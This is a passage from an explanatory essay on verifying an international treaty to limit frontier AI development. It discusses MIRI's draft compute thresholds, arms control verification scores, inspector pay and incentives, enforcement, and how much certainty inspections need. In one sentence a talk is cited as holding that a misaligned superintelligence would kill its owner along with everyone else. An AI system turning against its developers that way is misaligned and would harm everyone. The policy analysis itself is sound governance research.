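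The draft fixes some of the problems with counting operations. It uses either the raw total or the total converted to a standard number format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by changing formats. It also avoids arguments about intentions by presuming that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would be subject to monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the cluster limit supports the ban well. But they would reach 10²² in 18 days, so a developer could cross the lower threshold on an unmonitored cluster.

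If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall outside the ban in about two and a half years. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well as training. Inspectors would find research much harder to check than chips, since a better training method may be only a few lines of code. MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses and says it isn't well versed in international law.

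### Which treaties inspect closely

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 to see whether states design stricter verification for more dangerous weapons. The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for satellites and similar monitoring have lower weights.

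| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| BWC | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
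| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Biological weapons are extremely dangerous, yet the Biological Weapons Convention scored about half as high as the Open Skies Treaty. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand strict inspections of each other, and both were able to. Treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

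The weights are a matter of judgement, and Wan and colleagues provide a tool for changing them. The scores also measure a treaty's provisions, which countries may stop following. New START has the second-highest score, but Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, although Iran was still complying at the time.

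Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting rules and triggered checks for AI more easily than deep access to models and training data. Their results weaken the case for a single global inspectorate with strong powers. A strict treaty between the United States and China, with a looser one for other states, would fit those results better.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people who work on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civil nuclear programme stays civil, while arms control inspectors check that rival states keep to the limits they have agreed. MIRI's draft needs both kinds, because it would restrict the leading AI powers and stop every other country from catching up.

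### Judging what is dangerous

Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore expect that AI inspectors, unlike chemical inspectors, will have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

The example makes chemical inspection look easier than it is. Only 11 of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2025 were at Schedule 1 sites, and most were at plants that make unscheduled chemicals for ordinary purposes. Inspectors at those plants don't have to judge danger because governments already did so when they wrote the treaty.

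An AI treaty could spare its inspectors the same judgement by giving them a number to check, as MIRI's draft does. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives a practical reason to prefer such rules. The more finely a treaty separates acceptable from unacceptable computing, the less likely inspectors are to detect a violation in time. But the treaty may set the number at the wrong level.

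AI Frontiers suggests measuring how much a model's capability increases during post-training and blocking its release if the gain is too large. Inspectors would compare test results from before and after post-training instead of deciding what counts as dangerous. They would still need reliable tests, and the governments would have to agree on the largest gain to allow.

### Protecting secrets

A leading AI company's secrets are probably worth more than a paint factory's, and foreign governments also want them. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that cyber weapons depend on secrecy and lose most of their value once an enemy knows about them, whereas counting the explosives in a store doesn't make them less powerful.

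Even routine reports can reveal sensitive information. Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a series of totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

Lawfare proposes a cryptographic solution in which one side runs an agreed program on its private data and proves that the result is correct without showing the data. For example, a company could prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact total.

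This protects a single answer better than a series of them. If inspectors could also ask whether the run had exceeded any other figure, they could halve the possible range with each question and, after ten questions, find the total to within about a thousandth of the original range. A treaty would therefore have to limit what inspectors can ask. Daley would have experts test how much information repeated questions leak, and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that these protections would hold up against a hostile government.

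Daley also thinks the problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying provides less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis by AI can make this worse, because it helps inspectors work out secrets as well as detect violations.

### Hiring inspectors and updating rules

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The companies under inspection would be the most likely to hire the inspectors away. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years.

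Governments could solve much of this by paying high salaries. A hundred inspectors earning $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than the price of the $120 million chip order that Nvidia's staff had to check. Many inspectors could earn less, because comparing serial numbers with an inventory is closer to auditing than to AI research. But a treaty that relied on testing models would need many of the highly paid inspectors, and some of them might be lenient with a company they hoped to join.

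Keeping the rules up to date is harder for AI than for chemical weapons. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the CWC's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

MIRI's answer is to let the head of the agency immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of permitted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it. The Council would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority vote. In 30 days, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 14 per cent at the sixfold rate, so this procedure would easily keep up. Getting governments to accept it would be difficult, since an official could make a legal training run illegal overnight.

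### States that nobody can force

Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. Their automatic trigger would remove the need for an accuser, but inspectors would still have to get into the country, and somebody would have to act on their findings. The IAEA can't punish a state itself. Wasil and colleagues explain that it reports violations to its member states and the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such action, including the United States and China, the two countries most likely to train a prohibited model.

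MIRI's draft gives the same five countries permanent seats on its 15-member Executive Council, but no veto. An accused state could still block a challenge inspection more easily than under the CWC. Blocking one under the CWC takes 31 of the 41 votes on that treaty's Executive Council. MIRI's draft requires a majority in favour, so eight votes against would be enough. Copying the CWC's rule would fix this.

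Voting rules matter only if the major powers join. Emery-Xu and colleagues say these powers have been unwilling to accept invasive monitoring. The American inspectors at Votkinsk are evidence against this, as are the OPCW's inspections of American, Russian and Chinese chemical plants. But the Votkinsk inspectors were looking for one type of missile at a factory gate, and would have learned much less than an inspector inside a leading AI company's data centre.

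### A weapon without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues have a better argument about what states are willing to give up. They find no clear case of major powers agreeing to hold back a powerful weapon when nothing else could do the same job. Countries that gave up biological weapons could rely on more useful nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty when the technology hardly worked, and the United States withdrew once it looked more promising. The CWC fits this pattern because armies that gave up nerve gas still had plenty of other weapons. If advanced AI gives a country a large military advantage, there may be no substitute for it.

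*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, replies that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have much less reason to want one. The argument doesn't apply to AI that is merely very good at hacking or planning battles, and a government may not know in advance which kind it is building.

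Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Daley is more cautious about the incentives, because a leading country that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits would be easiest to agree on before either side pulls far ahead, but they worry that limits could keep more competitors close to a breakthrough, giving each more reason to cheat.

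One alternative to inspections is an international monopoly. In 1946 an American committee concluded that inspections alone offered "no prospect of security" against nuclear weapons, and proposed that an international body control everything from uranium mines onwards. A similar body for AI could control the supply of advanced chips and do the riskiest work itself. Inspectors would not need to study each country's training runs, because countries would not have enough chips to attempt a dangerous one. But whoever captured the body would have enormous power, and the 1946 proposal failed.

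Governments might also reduce risks without a treaty. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China separately make their own systems safer, for their own security, and use talks to learn about each other's safety practices. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid global progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

### How much certainty is enough

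In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted seven. The talks failed, although Daley notes that there were other differences too. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

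If ten tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a bomb, inspectors choosing at random would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 70 per cent chance with seven. If 100 tremors looked suspicious, the chances would be 3 and 7 per cent. Science could help narrow the list, but it couldn't determine how large a risk either government should accept. Daley says that both numbers of visits were political judgements.

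Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always point to ways of cheating. For example, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would hide a test depended on the rock, the construction and whether the digging gave the project away. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with some people treating every imaginable evasion as proof that a treaty can't work.

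Panda likewise argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, though he recognises that governments find this harder when a technology is more dangerous. MIRI builds its draft around the worst case because it thinks nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once. If five governments each made one secret attempt and inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching each, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one went undetected. That risk would be unacceptable if MIRI is right about the danger, but much more tolerable if a successful cheat gained only a few months' lead, and the prospect of being caught would probably deter some of the five.

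How certain verification must be therefore depends on the treaty's purpose. Daley discusses an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still carry them out. An undetected run would matter less under that agreement than under a ban. Daley calls the agreement a weaker bargain than a limit on capability, but a useful one, because it would reduce the chance of a nasty surprise.

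Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for governments to stop it. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s takes 29 days. If the monitoring network took ten days to detect the run, the agency took one day to approve an inspection and the inspectors took four days to confirm the violation, governments would have two weeks to respond. On a million chips, the same run would finish in three days, and the developer could have copied the model before inspectors knew about the run.

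Governments could start testing these methods before they agree on a treaty. Panda recommends preparing the technical work even if political agreement seems unlikely. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, beginning with national or unofficial exercises. In these, government agencies, AI companies and chip makers would find out what each method can detect, how quickly it works and which secrets it reveals.
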